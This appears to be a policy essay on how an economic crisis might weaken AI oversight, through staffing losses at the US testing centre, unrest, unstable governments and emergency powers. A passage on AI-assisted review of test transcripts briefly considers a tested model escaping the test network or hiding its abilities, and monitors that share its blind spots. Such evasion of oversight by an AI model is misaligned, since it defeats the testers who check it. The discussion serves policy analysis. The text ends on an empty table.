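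New federal employees are the easiest to dismiss because they usually spend their first year on probation, with little legal protection. A government that wants to cut staff quickly therefore starts with them, which hits new agencies hardest because more of their staff are recent hires. In February 2025, Meyer wrote that the administration was reportedly about to fire as many as 500 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent institute, and that most of the centre's staff were still on probation. The centre could therefore have lost most of its staff.

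Dismissals nevertheless account for a minority of the losses. GAO examined a group of agencies and found that, of the probationary employees who left in 2025, 17.8 percent left involuntarily, 3.6 percent transferred to another agency and 78.6 percent left by choice. The last group includes people who accepted the resignation offer, some of whom probably expected to lose their jobs anyway. Still, the figures suggest that a government can empty an office largely by making people want to leave, and those with the best offers elsewhere can leave first.

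In an emergency, oversight can also stop even if every inspector keeps their job. The US Food and Drug Administration postponed almost all its inspections of foreign drug factories in March 2020 because of COVID-19. From then until October 1, it carried out three such inspections, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the previous two years, according to GAO. The agency relied instead on factories' records and foreign regulators' inspections. In fiscal 2023, it still inspected 36 percent fewer drug factories than in fiscal 2019, partly because it had too few experienced investigators.

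AI testers don't need to visit factories, so a pandemic would disrupt their work less than that of inspectors who do. An economic crisis is more likely to disrupt it by getting them reassigned. Unemployment offices with failing computer systems would need good engineers, and ministers would want advice on which jobs AI was about to replace. Britain is exposed to this because its AI Security Institute has close links to the prime minister. Jade Leung is both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. According to Transformer, such links help explain the institute's influence in government. In a slump, though, a prime minister might need her to work full-time on unemployment.

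Staff cuts also weaken oversight of older, more familiar dangers. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reports a GAO finding that staff losses had reduced checks on the security of nuclear material. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, had lost more staff than it had gained through recent hiring. AI oversight is unlikely to be exempt from general staff cuts if nuclear security is not.

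Lost experience also takes a long time to replace. Agencies that do scientific work lost about 118,000 employees, or 14 percent, on net between September 2024 and February 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026). Max Stier, whose organisation counted them, expects the effects to last for decades. The total includes the Forest Service and the National Park Service, so it is a poor measure of lost AI expertise, but his point applies to any team whose members learn mainly from one another.

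### What happened at CAISSI without a recession

The American testing centre went through several of these losses in 2025 and 2026, when the economy was growing and unemployment was low.

The cuts began at its parent institute, NIST. More than 700 people left in 2025, only about 80 through the resignation offer, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies. NIST started with about 3,400 employees, so it lost roughly a fifth. The total includes 89 jobs at a laboratory that tests the government's encryption, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Several of NIST's senior cybersecurity experts also left. Nick Reese, a former homeland security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that their knowledge would be hard to replace and that industry would get less usable research from NIST.

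The centre survived with a new name, but some of the president's advisers disliked its work. In July 2025, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST to evaluate the safety of models. He wanted the institute to return to standards and measurement and leave the evaluations to industry, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. This is a coherent view of a standards institute's purpose, and it is unrelated to saving money.

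In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. He was out after four days, according to a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026). Accounts of the reason differ, but none suggests that he was bad at the job. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports that a department official said only that it had decided on a different direction. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic.

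His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna's letter lists Fall among the directors the White House reportedly forced out, but the evidence that he was forced out is weaker than it is for Burns. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official says that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. The Associated Press reported that in November the director of NIST was still running the centre on top of his own job.

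The centre also lost most of its ability to communicate publicly. It had published detailed findings, such as its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Republican senator Budd (2026) cited that evaluation in a letter defending the government's capacity to test AI. In May 2026, White House officials told the centre to take down an announcement about testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to Hindustan Times. The order to stop publishing assessments followed in June.

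That halt was not quite complete. In July, NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment by the centre and its British counterpart of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna cites this assessment in the letter where he complains that the centre no longer publishes findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. Because the assessment covered a foreign model and had a British co-author, it doesn't suggest that the public would have learned of similar problems in an American model.

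In October, the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, according to a report in The Information that CNA summarised. They would report to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and to Kratsios, who had wanted NIST to do less safety evaluation. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI were made. It is unclear whether any of them had moved by November.

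The White House can argue that testers who work near the president's advisers might have more influence. Fall's staff appear to have tested Mythos before the government restricted it in 2026, but Transformer found that their evaluations had little influence on the decision. However, the agencies taking over part of the work have staffing problems too. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which is helping to design the secret tests for frontier models, has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center.

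This history weakens the drain argument as a claim about crises, because the government lost specialists and directors without a recession. The centre was also not short of money by its own standards. Transformer estimates that it had about 15 million dollars in 2026, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. If the centre shrinks during a recession in 2027, the recession may not be the cause, because the decline began earlier. A crisis could also do less further damage, because the centre already lacks a permanent director and regular publications.

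The history also makes a cut to the centre's budget more believable, even though it would save little. Officials who dislike an agency's work may want to cut its budget anyway, and a recession would give them a respectable excuse.

The evidence that political decisions drive out experts is stronger for NIST as a whole than for the centre. NIST lost people with decades of experience. The centre has lost staff too, but two people familiar with its work told Transformer in the summer that it was still testing frontier models as before. If the testers stay, a new director with the president's support could probably restore much of the centre's influence within months.

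### Would a recession send engineers into government?

A recession can also improve the public workforce. In *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers* (2020), Markus Nagler, Marc Piopiunik and Martin West studied about 33,000 teachers in Florida's public schools. Teachers who started their careers in a recession were about 0.10 standard deviations more effective at raising mathematics scores than those who started in better times. The difference for reading scores was about half as large.

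This is probably because businesses hire fewer graduates in a recession, so some people who would have earned more elsewhere become teachers. Nagler and colleagues checked whether weaker recession-era teachers had quit in greater numbers, but this did not explain the result.

The same effect would occur in AI testing only if experts' private job offers got worse while the government was still hiring. A slump caused by AI displacing workers would do little to worsen offers for the most valuable experts, because AI companies would be selling more than ever and could keep paying their researchers. Software companies would be laying people off, however, so a testing agency could find good programmers and security engineers to build its test networks. It would still struggle to hire people who know how frontier models behave.

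An investment bust looks more promising, but even a large fall in share prices would not close the pay gap. If shares lost 40 percent of their value, a researcher with a salary of 400,000 dollars and shares worth 1.5 million would still have a package worth 1.3 million, more than six times the federal maximum. The government would benefit only if AI companies dismissed researchers or went bankrupt. The chip-rental companies that Gensler expects to fail employ engineers who run data centres and would need training to evaluate models.

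The US Department of Veterans Affairs set a modest precedent after the large technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023, when it recruited laid-off workers and raised its pay for technology specialists. It could do this because it had vacancies and money. In an AI bust that also hurt tax revenue, a hiring freeze could stop the government from hiring just when good people were available. Laid-off researchers who need income may also take other jobs first, because federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a post, not counting any wait for a security clearance.

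Conflict-of-interest rules would put off some candidates. US officials generally have to sell shares in companies their work affects, or stay out of decisions about them, and few people want to sell just after a crash. The government can defer the tax on the sale, but the seller would still get the lower price. The researchers who became available in a bust would also have worked for companies such as Anthropic, and by several accounts Burns lost his job because he had worked there.

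Britain seems better placed than the United States to gain technical staff from a crisis. Its institute already pays more than most of the civil service and has recruited people from AI companies without dismissing them for that background. The United States could do the same if the White House wanted to, and Nextgov/FCW found that the administration was trying to hire technology staff again in early 2026. But candidates who saw the government dismiss new employees in 2025 may want more job security than a probationary contract offers.

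### Could AI do the testers' work?

A testing agency that can't hire enough people could give some of the work to AI. Models can already write much of the software for a test and try thousands of ways to get around another model's safeguards. The British institute also publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, so a small agency doesn't have to build everything itself.

AI would probably save testers the most time by reading the records. If a model makes 100 attempts at a task and each takes 300 steps, a tester has 30,000 steps to read. At ten seconds a step, that takes 83 hours, or about two working weeks. If an AI system reads them first and flags the most suspicious 2 percent, the tester can read those 600 steps in less than two hours.

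It is hard to know what the AI reader missed. Suppose the tester checks a random 500 of the 29,400 steps the AI reader did not flag and finds nothing wrong. By a standard statistical rule, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 500 of the unflagged steps contain a problem. But that still allows about 176 bad steps, and any one of them could be the step where the model found a way out of the test network.

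Testers can measure how well the AI reader catches bad steps by planting some. If they plant 50 and it finds 45, it misses about a tenth of the problems that people thought to plant, but perhaps far more of those nobody thought of. The best reader may also come from the company whose model is under test and share that model's blind spots. Using a rival company's model helps, but it may share some of them too, because developers train their models in similar ways.

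Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT Sloan and co-author of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), expects this kind of checking to become the scarce resource across the economy. In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he says that AI can produce ever more work, but someone still has to confirm that it is right and take responsibility for it. The ability to do that comes from years of experience and doesn't grow with AI output. He calls the difference between what machines produce and what people can check the "Measurability Gap".

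He also thinks automation will reduce the number of people who can check AI's work. Companies stop hiring juniors because AI does junior work, so fewer people gain the experience they need to become experts. The remaining experts correct the AI's mistakes, and developers can train the next model on those corrections.

If Catalini is right, an economic boom in which AI displaces workers would make AI testers more expensive, because banks, hospitals and law firms would also be looking for people who can tell when an AI system has gone wrong. Mass unemployment would not ease the shortage much, since an accountant who has lost her job to AI can't immediately judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. The gap between government and private pay for testers would then be wider than it is now, even if the government had plenty of tax revenue.

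Catalini's argument is a theory with little data behind it so far. He expects AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, but the American employment figures for November 2026 show nothing on that scale. Checking may also be less scarce than he thinks, because he says AI can learn any task whose results people can track and grade, and much of an evaluator's routine work, such as scoring attempts, fits that description. But he also names frontier research and regulation among the fields that are hardest to automate, and judging whether a new model is safe enough to release involves both. AI tools would therefore let a testing agency manage with fewer people, but those it still needed would be the hardest to recruit.

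Catalini's remedies include software that condenses an AI agent's behaviour into a few signals a person can check, as a cockpit does for a pilot, and simulated cases on which beginners can practise. A testing agency has unusually good material for such training in the records of its own past tests, including the mistakes, but it would also need beginners to train. If it stopped hiring them during a two-year freeze, it could keep up its output for a while by relying on AI, but after its senior testers left, it might have nobody who could tell whether the tools were wrong.

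## Social unrest and unstable governments

Even if an agency keeps its testers, the government has to stay in office long enough to act on their findings. An economic crisis can weaken a government in five steps.

1. People lose their jobs, or the government cuts the services and benefits they rely on.
2. They blame someone for it and find a way to organise.
3. They strike, march or riot.
4. The government sends in the police, gives way, or does both.
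5. The governing parties lose votes or coalition partners, and a weaker government takes over.

Unrest occupies police, courts and ministers, usually for days or weeks. Losing a majority can delay oversight for years, because the government struggles to pass contested laws and new ministers have to learn about AI from the beginning.

The time that officials lose to unrest probably matters less. The police who respond to riots aren't the people who test AI models. When riots spread from London to other English cities in August 2011, the prime minister came home from holiday and recalled Parliament, and some courts sat through the night, but the riots were over within a week. A similar week would affect oversight only if an urgent decision about a model needed the prime minister.

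The effect of a change of government on AI oversight depends on the country. New British ministers could close the AI Security Institute without a vote in Parliament, because no statute requires it to exist. An American president serves a fixed term, but the president's party can lose Congress within two years. The European Commission is less vulnerable to unrest, since riots in one member state wouldn't remove it and the AI Act would stay in force.

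### Budget cuts and protest

In *Austerity and anarchy* (2020), the economists Ponticelli and Voth studied unrest in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008, using counts of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions taken from the New York Times. In years when governments increased spending as a share of GDP, countries averaged fewer than 1.4 of these events. The average was 2.7 when governments cut spending by more than 3 percent of GDP, and about 4 when they cut it by 5 percent or more. Tax rises made little difference.

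A recession could cause both the cuts and the protests, so Ponticelli and Voth looked for cuts with another cause. Governments tend to copy their neighbours, so a government is more likely to cut spending the year after several nearby countries do, whatever the mood at home. They used the variation in cuts that came from this copying to estimate the effect of the cuts themselves on protests.

A simple comparison suggests that a government spending cut of 2.5 percent of GDP adds 0.16 unrest events a year for every 10 million people. A second method, which uses neighbouring countries' past cuts to predict a country's own, gives an estimate of 1.7. For a country of about 69 million people, such as Britain, that is between one and twelve extra events a year. Ponticelli and Voth suspect that the low figure is too low, because governments avoid cuts when they expect unrest. The high figure is also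 uncertain, because neighbours' past cuts predict a country's own only moderately well.

The state of the economy affected unrest less than spending cuts did. According to the simple estimates, if GDP falls by 2 percent, raising the cut from 1 to 10 percent of GDP increases the expected number of unrest events from 0.11 to 0.72 per 10 million people. If the cut stays at 1 percent and GDP falls by 10 percent instead of 2, the number rises only to 0.27. In an AI-caused slump, cutting spending to reduce the deficit might therefore cause more unrest than the slump itself. Benefits that rise automatically with unemployment would reduce that risk.

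The link between cuts and unrest appeared only in full democracies and was concentrated in countries with more telephones per person, where people could organise more easily. Both results make the study relevant today. But many of the events were small, and a peaceful gathering of 100 people counted if the newspaper reported it. Protests also don't necessarily bring a government down. Earlier research cited by Ponticelli and Voth found that voters don't usually punish governments for austerity.

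### Banking crises and smaller majorities

Voters seem to punish governments for financial crises. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compares the years before and after major banking crises, using 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a crisis, the far right's vote share rose by about 30 percent relative to its previous level. In simple averages, it rose from about 6 to 10 percent. The far left made no comparable gains. Demonstrations, riots and general strikes rose from about 1.2 a year to just under 3.

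Since the Second World War, governing parties have also lost about 4.4 percentage points of the vote after a crisis, and more than one additional party has entered parliament on average. Governing parties typically have about half the vote, so a loss of that size can easily end their majority. Sweden's governing alliance, for example, lost its majority in 2010. Governments with less support were less stable. In the years after a crisis, a government whose vote share was 14.5 points lower could expect roughly one more major political crisis every three years.

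Funke and colleagues then checked whether any bad recession has the same effects. They compared recessions that came with a banking crisis, ordinary recessions, and slumps without a banking crisis that were deeper than the average banking-crisis recession. The figures below are approximate and cover elections and protests since 1950.

| Outcome | Recession with a banking crisis | Ordinary recession | Deep slump without a banking crisis |
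|---|---|---|---|
| Governing parties' vote, year 3 | 7 percent lower | Unchanged | 9 percent higher |
| Street protests, year 4 | 29 percent above trend | At trend | 4 percent above trend, which could be chance |
| Far-right vote, year 5 | 36 percent higher | 9 percent higher, which could be chance | 29 percent higher, but very uncertain |

Ordinary recessions had little political effect. In deep slumps without a banking crisis, voters seem to have rallied behind the government for a while, although the far right may have gained nearly as much as after a banking crisis. There were too few such slumps to be sure.

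An AI investment bust might not count as a financial crisis in this sense, because Funke and colleagues include only crises of the banking system, not stock-market crashes. If shareholders bore most of the losses, as they did after the dot-com boom, the political effects could be mild. If the opaque loans that worry Jared Bernstein brought down banks, the effects would probably be much larger. Slow displacement of workers while banks stay healthy looks more like an ordinary recession.

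The comparison may not hold, because it depends on why banking crises make voters so angry. Funke and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that voters excuse a slump caused by an oil shock or a war but see a financial crisis as avoidable, and that they resent bailouts. People who lost their jobs to AI might be just as unforgiving, because the heads of AI companies had warned of large job losses and continued anyway. In that case, a slump caused by AI job losses could have political effects like those of a banking crisis, even if no banks failed.

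Most of the effects disappear within ten years, and the far-right gains are no longer statistically significant after the eighth year. Frontier AI develops faster than that. If the alignment window lasts only two or three years, a government could lack a working majority for all of it.

### The threshing-machine riots of 1830 to 1832

Neither study covers people who lost work to a machine, but Voth and another economist, Bruno Caprettini, found such a case in the English countryside. Farm labourers there earned up to half their winter income by beating grain out of its husks by hand. A horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. From the summer of 1830, labourers burned farm buildings, smashed machines and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 incidents took place in 45 counties within two years.

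Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage Against the Machines*, searched old newspapers and farming surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes in England and Wales had threshing machines. Newspaper advertisements for farm sales often listed the machines. The probability of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent elsewhere.

Differences in soil provide a way to test whether the machines caused the riots. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and the share of heavy clay in a parish's soil helps to predict how much wheat its farmers grew. Parishes with more heavy clay had fewer machines, presumably for reasons unrelated to local politics, and they also had fewer riots. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The simple comparison gives between 0.35 and 0.39 additional riots per machine, while the soil method gives more than 6. Newspapers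 mentioned only some of the machines, which may explain part of the gap.

Machines were not the only cause. Only about 5 percent of parishes had a recorded machine, and roughly nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had none on record. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues think other writers have greatly exaggerated the labourers' fear of machines, according to Caprettini and Voth's policy brief *Rage against the machines* (2018). The evidence from the soil makes it hard to dismiss machines as a cause, but hunger, low wages and resentment of the authorities could have spread the riots well beyond the farms that used machines.

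Farmers adopted the machines faster after 1810, yet the riots began only in 1830, after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Displacement can apparently make people poorer for years before something else sets off unrest. An investment bust could set it off if it followed several years of AI layoffs.

There was less unrest in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. The policy brief also reports suggestive evidence that machines provoked fewer riots in parishes with more generous poor relief. Displaced office workers may find it harder to get other work. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that earlier machines pushed people out of manual work and into work that required more thinking, whereas AI competes for that work too.

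### Office workers and the China shock

The farm labourers who took part in the Swing riots of 1830 couldn't vote, so rioting was one of the few ways to make Parliament notice them. Accountants and programmers can vote, donate, sue and get their complaints into newspapers, and many have enough savings to live on for a few months. They would probably express their anger more through elections than through arson. Police would be less occupied than they were during the Swing riots, but governments could lose more seats.

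The effect of Chinese imports on American politics suggests that AI job losses could cause political upheaval without mass unemployment. Hindustan Times' *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* reports that perhaps 2 million Americans lost their jobs between 1999 and 2011 because of China's entry into world trade. That is about 14,000 a month, whereas US employers lay off roughly 2 million people in a typical month. Yet this "China shock" helped Donald Trump win the presidency and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s, according to the article.

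The losses mattered so much partly because many were in factory towns in closely divided states. Trump won the 2016 election by fewer than 80,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin combined. With a margin that small, almost any grievance could have decided the result, so the China shock was at most one cause among several.

The China shock casts doubt on the idea that a backlash against AI would need a large rise in unemployment. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* set the threshold at a rise of two percentage points, or about 3.4 million people in today's labour force. The China shock eliminated fewer jobs than that over twelve years. Hindustan Times argues that office workers have more political and social influence than factory workers did, so even a small number of layoffs could provoke a backlash. But office jobs are concentrated in big cities, most of which vote reliably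 for one party, so anger there might change fewer election results.

### Protest over AI and jobs in 2026

The strongest opposition to AI that Hindustan Times describes in 2026 is to data centres, not layoffs. The article calls it "furious" and a hint of what may come, but gives no figures for protests or participants. It is also unclear how much of this anger is about jobs. People near a planned data centre may be more worried about their electricity bills, since Goldman Sachs expects data centres to account for 8.5 percent of peak US power demand in 2027, up from 4.1 percent in 2025.

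Nothing here is comparable to the Swing riots. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November, so there were not millions of newly displaced workers to protest.

Two earlier American strikes were more clearly about automation. Hollywood screenwriters stopped work for nearly five months in 2023, and their new contract prevented studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. Dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get it, but they did win protection against fully automated equipment, as reported by Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*

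The strikers had some power because studios and ports still needed them, but people whom AI has already replaced can't threaten to stop working. Carvalho goes much further, arguing that rich countries built their welfare states to prevent revolution, and that those in power would have little reason to make such concessions once AI could do the work and fight the wars. He presents this as an unlikely worst case. In the next few years, displaced workers could still vote.

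### Does unrest make governments deal with its cause?

Unrest could also strengthen oversight. If people who lose their jobs to AI protest, ministers would find it hard to ignore AI and might regulate the companies that build it.

Protests sometimes get results quickly. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2011) reported that governments soon reversed cuts that had led to unrest, though the 2020 version of the study omits this finding. Two cases the study describes fit it. Italian unions protested against pension cuts in the autumn of 1994, and the government dropped most of them in December. The government fell three weeks later, when a coalition partner left over this and other disputes. In late 1995, French public workers went on strike against Prime Minister Alain Juppé's spending plan. He withdrew the part that affected their pensions, and his side lost the next parliamentary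 election in 1997.

The government responded to the riots of 1830 mainly by acting against the rioters. It sent the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government later commuted. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men but not to farm labourers. In 1834, Parliament made poor relief harsher, although generous relief seems to have kept some parishes calm.

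The rioters did more than Parliament to slow the spread of threshing machines. They attacked 514 of them in the second half of 1830, and Caprettini and Voth found that farmers in the affected areas then avoided installing new ones. An earlier version of their paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that the slowdown lasted for decades and that patenting also fell. If AI followed this pattern, employers in some places would use less of it, but the technology would be no safer.

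The response to the China shock was better aimed, since the tariffs at least applied to imports. But the first large tariffs came in 2018, seven years after the period in which those 2 million people lost their jobs, and many of the factories had long since closed. The tariffs also applied to goods and countries that had little to do with the original losses. A seven-year delay would be worse for AI, because ChatGPT has existed for only four years.

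The Italian and French governments could satisfy protesters by abandoning a plan, which is much easier than setting up a regulator. A law on frontier AI would need a majority in the legislature, and unrest tends to shrink majorities. A government under pressure to act against AI companies, but too weak to pass a law, might issue emergency decrees instead.

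## Emergency powers over AI developers

A government that can't get a new law through its legislature may still be able to use an old one. The American president has several, some of which don't require an emergency. Congress passed them before ChatGPT existed, so officials who want to control an AI company have to argue that it falls under laws about weapons production, sanctions and espionage.

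### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared a steel strike would leave the army short of weapons. Hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that no law gave him this power and that he couldn't create it himself.

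Courts still use a test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. He gave the mills back, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

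Truman could have tried the Defense Production Act, which let the government requisition property, but his lawyers thought its procedures were too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The seizure powers that remain in other laws mostly concern war or factories that refuse military orders. A president who took over an AI company's data centres because of unemployment would probably have an even weaker legal case than Truman had.

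### The Defense Production Act

The rest of the Defense Production Act, or DPA, still gives the president a lot of influence over what American industry makes. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), written for members of Congress, describes the three remaining parts:

- Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before their other orders.
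- Title III lets him offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to companies that will produce more of what national defence needs.
- Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to set up voluntary agreements with industry.

To use Title I, the president has to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Suppose computing power met this test, and a developer had 100,000 chips, with 60,000 serving customers and 40,000 training its next model. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for the use of 30,000 chips, the developer would have to fill that order first. It would probably take the chips from training, because the customers are already paying. This would delay the next model considerably and give the Pentagon more computing power, but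 nobody would have checked whether the model was dangerous.

Title VII is more useful for oversight. It lets the government collect information from companies, a power the Biden administration used to learn about frontier models. It also gives companies that join a voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust claims. In June 2026 Trump used this provision to let weapons makers discuss their supply problems with the government, as reported in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI developers could use the same protection to agree on common safety tests, or on a pause, without fearing that a court would treat them as a cartel.

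The DPA was in force in early December 2026, but most of it was about to expire. It has always had an end date, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the expiration date as September 30, 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved it to December 11. Trump signed the act containing this extension on September 2. The same act funds federal agencies only until December 11, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

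If Congress failed to agree on anything by that date, the president would lose most of his DPA powers just as CAISSI ran out of money. The Act also lapsed in October and November 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new priority contracts during a lapse, although companies still have to carry out existing ones. A crisis that paralysed Congress could weaken the government's control over companies as well as its ability to test their products.

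### Sanctions and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, is the main law behind American sanctions. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes largely from abroad. The threat can be to the economy or to security. He can then block, prohibit or restrict certain transactions with foreigners (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs*, 2026).

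In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs. The tariffs ranged from 10 percent on imports from every trading partner to 145 percent on certain Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts's opinion starts from Congress's constitutional power to tax (excerpted in Rieders Travis, *Tariffs*).

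After this ruling, a president could hardly use IEEPA to impose an emergency tax on AI. Judges may also read other emergency laws more narrowly. But the president can still use sanctions to stop an AI company from selling to particular foreign customers or taking money from particular foreign investors. IEEPA exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and a company would surely argue that its chatbot's text is exempt too.

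### Export controls and supply-chain exclusion

The Commerce Department can restrict exports without an emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad if it believes that national security or foreign policy makes this necessary. It can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, and courts have little power to review the decision. The controls also cover sharing technology with many foreign citizens inside the United States, so they could stop some of an AI developer's researchers from working on its models. They don't cover sales to Americans or technology that a company has already published.

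Presidents can also trade away export controls. In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China for security reasons. That summer, Nvidia announced that sales would resume. Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China* reports that the reversal followed a private meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and was a concession in a deal for Chinese rare earths. Supporters said that China would get only an older chip and would keep depending on American technology. Even if they were right, the administration had put trade ahead of a restriction it had called necessary for security three months earlier.

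Supply-chain exclusion is a government purchasing power. The defence secretary can keep a supplier out of sensitive contracts if he finds that an adversary might use its product to sabotage or spy on military systems. Contractors may also have to stop using the product in their military work. The supplier can still sell to everyone else, but many large American companies do some work for the Pentagon, so the exclusion can cost it far more than its own government contracts.

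None of these laws lets the president forbid an American company to release a model to American customers. If he wanted a developer to delay a release for two months, he could threaten to order computing power for the military, cut off the developer's foreign customers, or exclude it from government work. The developer might well agree to wait to avoid these measures. The powers are therefore most useful as threats, and courts don't review a threat if the developer complies with it.

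Courts can also be slow to rule on the cases that do reach them. The steel seizure lasted less than two months, but importers paid the IEEPA tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs. An unlawful order could therefore stay in effect long enough to do some good if it delayed a dangerous model, or harm if it hurried one.

### Would an economic crisis count as an emergency?

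Officials can often describe an economic problem as a security problem. Oil prices rose sharply after the war with Iran began in February 2026. By October 22, crude oil cost more than 113 dollars a barrel and American drivers were paying 4.27 dollars a gallon for petrol (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act To Increase Petroleum Production*). That day Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to expand oil production, after determining that energy shortfalls put national defence at risk (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

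The armed forces run on petroleum, and the country was at war, but the administration also said the money would lower fuel prices for Americans. Experts doubted that claim in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Congressional elections were less than two weeks away. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that some of the DPA money had been going to projects including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The law normally requires Congress to approve large Title III projects of this kind, but the president can waive the law's requirements to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defence. Trump did so, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

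In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the DPA into a general tool for intervening in the economy. The publisher, the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes most such intervention, but the oil memorandum supports Grabow's argument.

A president would find it even easier to connect AI with national defence. In a memo early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the military to become an "AI-first warfighting force". Computing power probably meets the Defense Production Act's test even when the economy is healthy, so a president probably already has the legal authority to use the Act on AI companies. An economic crisis would add a motive to use it.

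A House bill would limit the use of Title I to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but no one had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. The bill might not change much, because a president can declare a national emergency alone. Trump declared one over energy in January 2025, when there was no fuel shortage.

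IEEPA is harder to invoke because it requires a foreign threat. If American companies replace American workers with American models, the threat is domestic. A president could still argue that cheap Chinese models were destroying jobs and restrict those models, but that would not limit the most capable systems and might win their developers more customers.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers issue emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. It defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Its list of what counts as damage to human welfare includes disruption to the supply of money, food, energy or communications, so a banking collapse could count, but the list doesn't include high unemployment. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after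 30 unless ministers make them again. Ministers didn't use these powers even for COVID-19, when they preferred ordinary public health law and a new act.

The European Union's emergency power is the one most explicitly tied to economic conditions. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member governments adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", especially if energy or other products run short. The Commission proposes the measures, the governments vote by qualified majority, and the European Parliament has no vote. The governments used Article 122 in 2020 to lend countries up to 100 billion euros to preserve jobs, and in 2022 to make fossil-fuel companies pay at least a third of their unusually high profits to the state. A similar levy on AI companies during a slump seems possible, but Article 122 would be an odd basis for a rule about dangerous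 models, and the AI Act already gives the Commission powers over those.

| Instrument | Trigger | Possible use on an AI developer | Would an economic crisis be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
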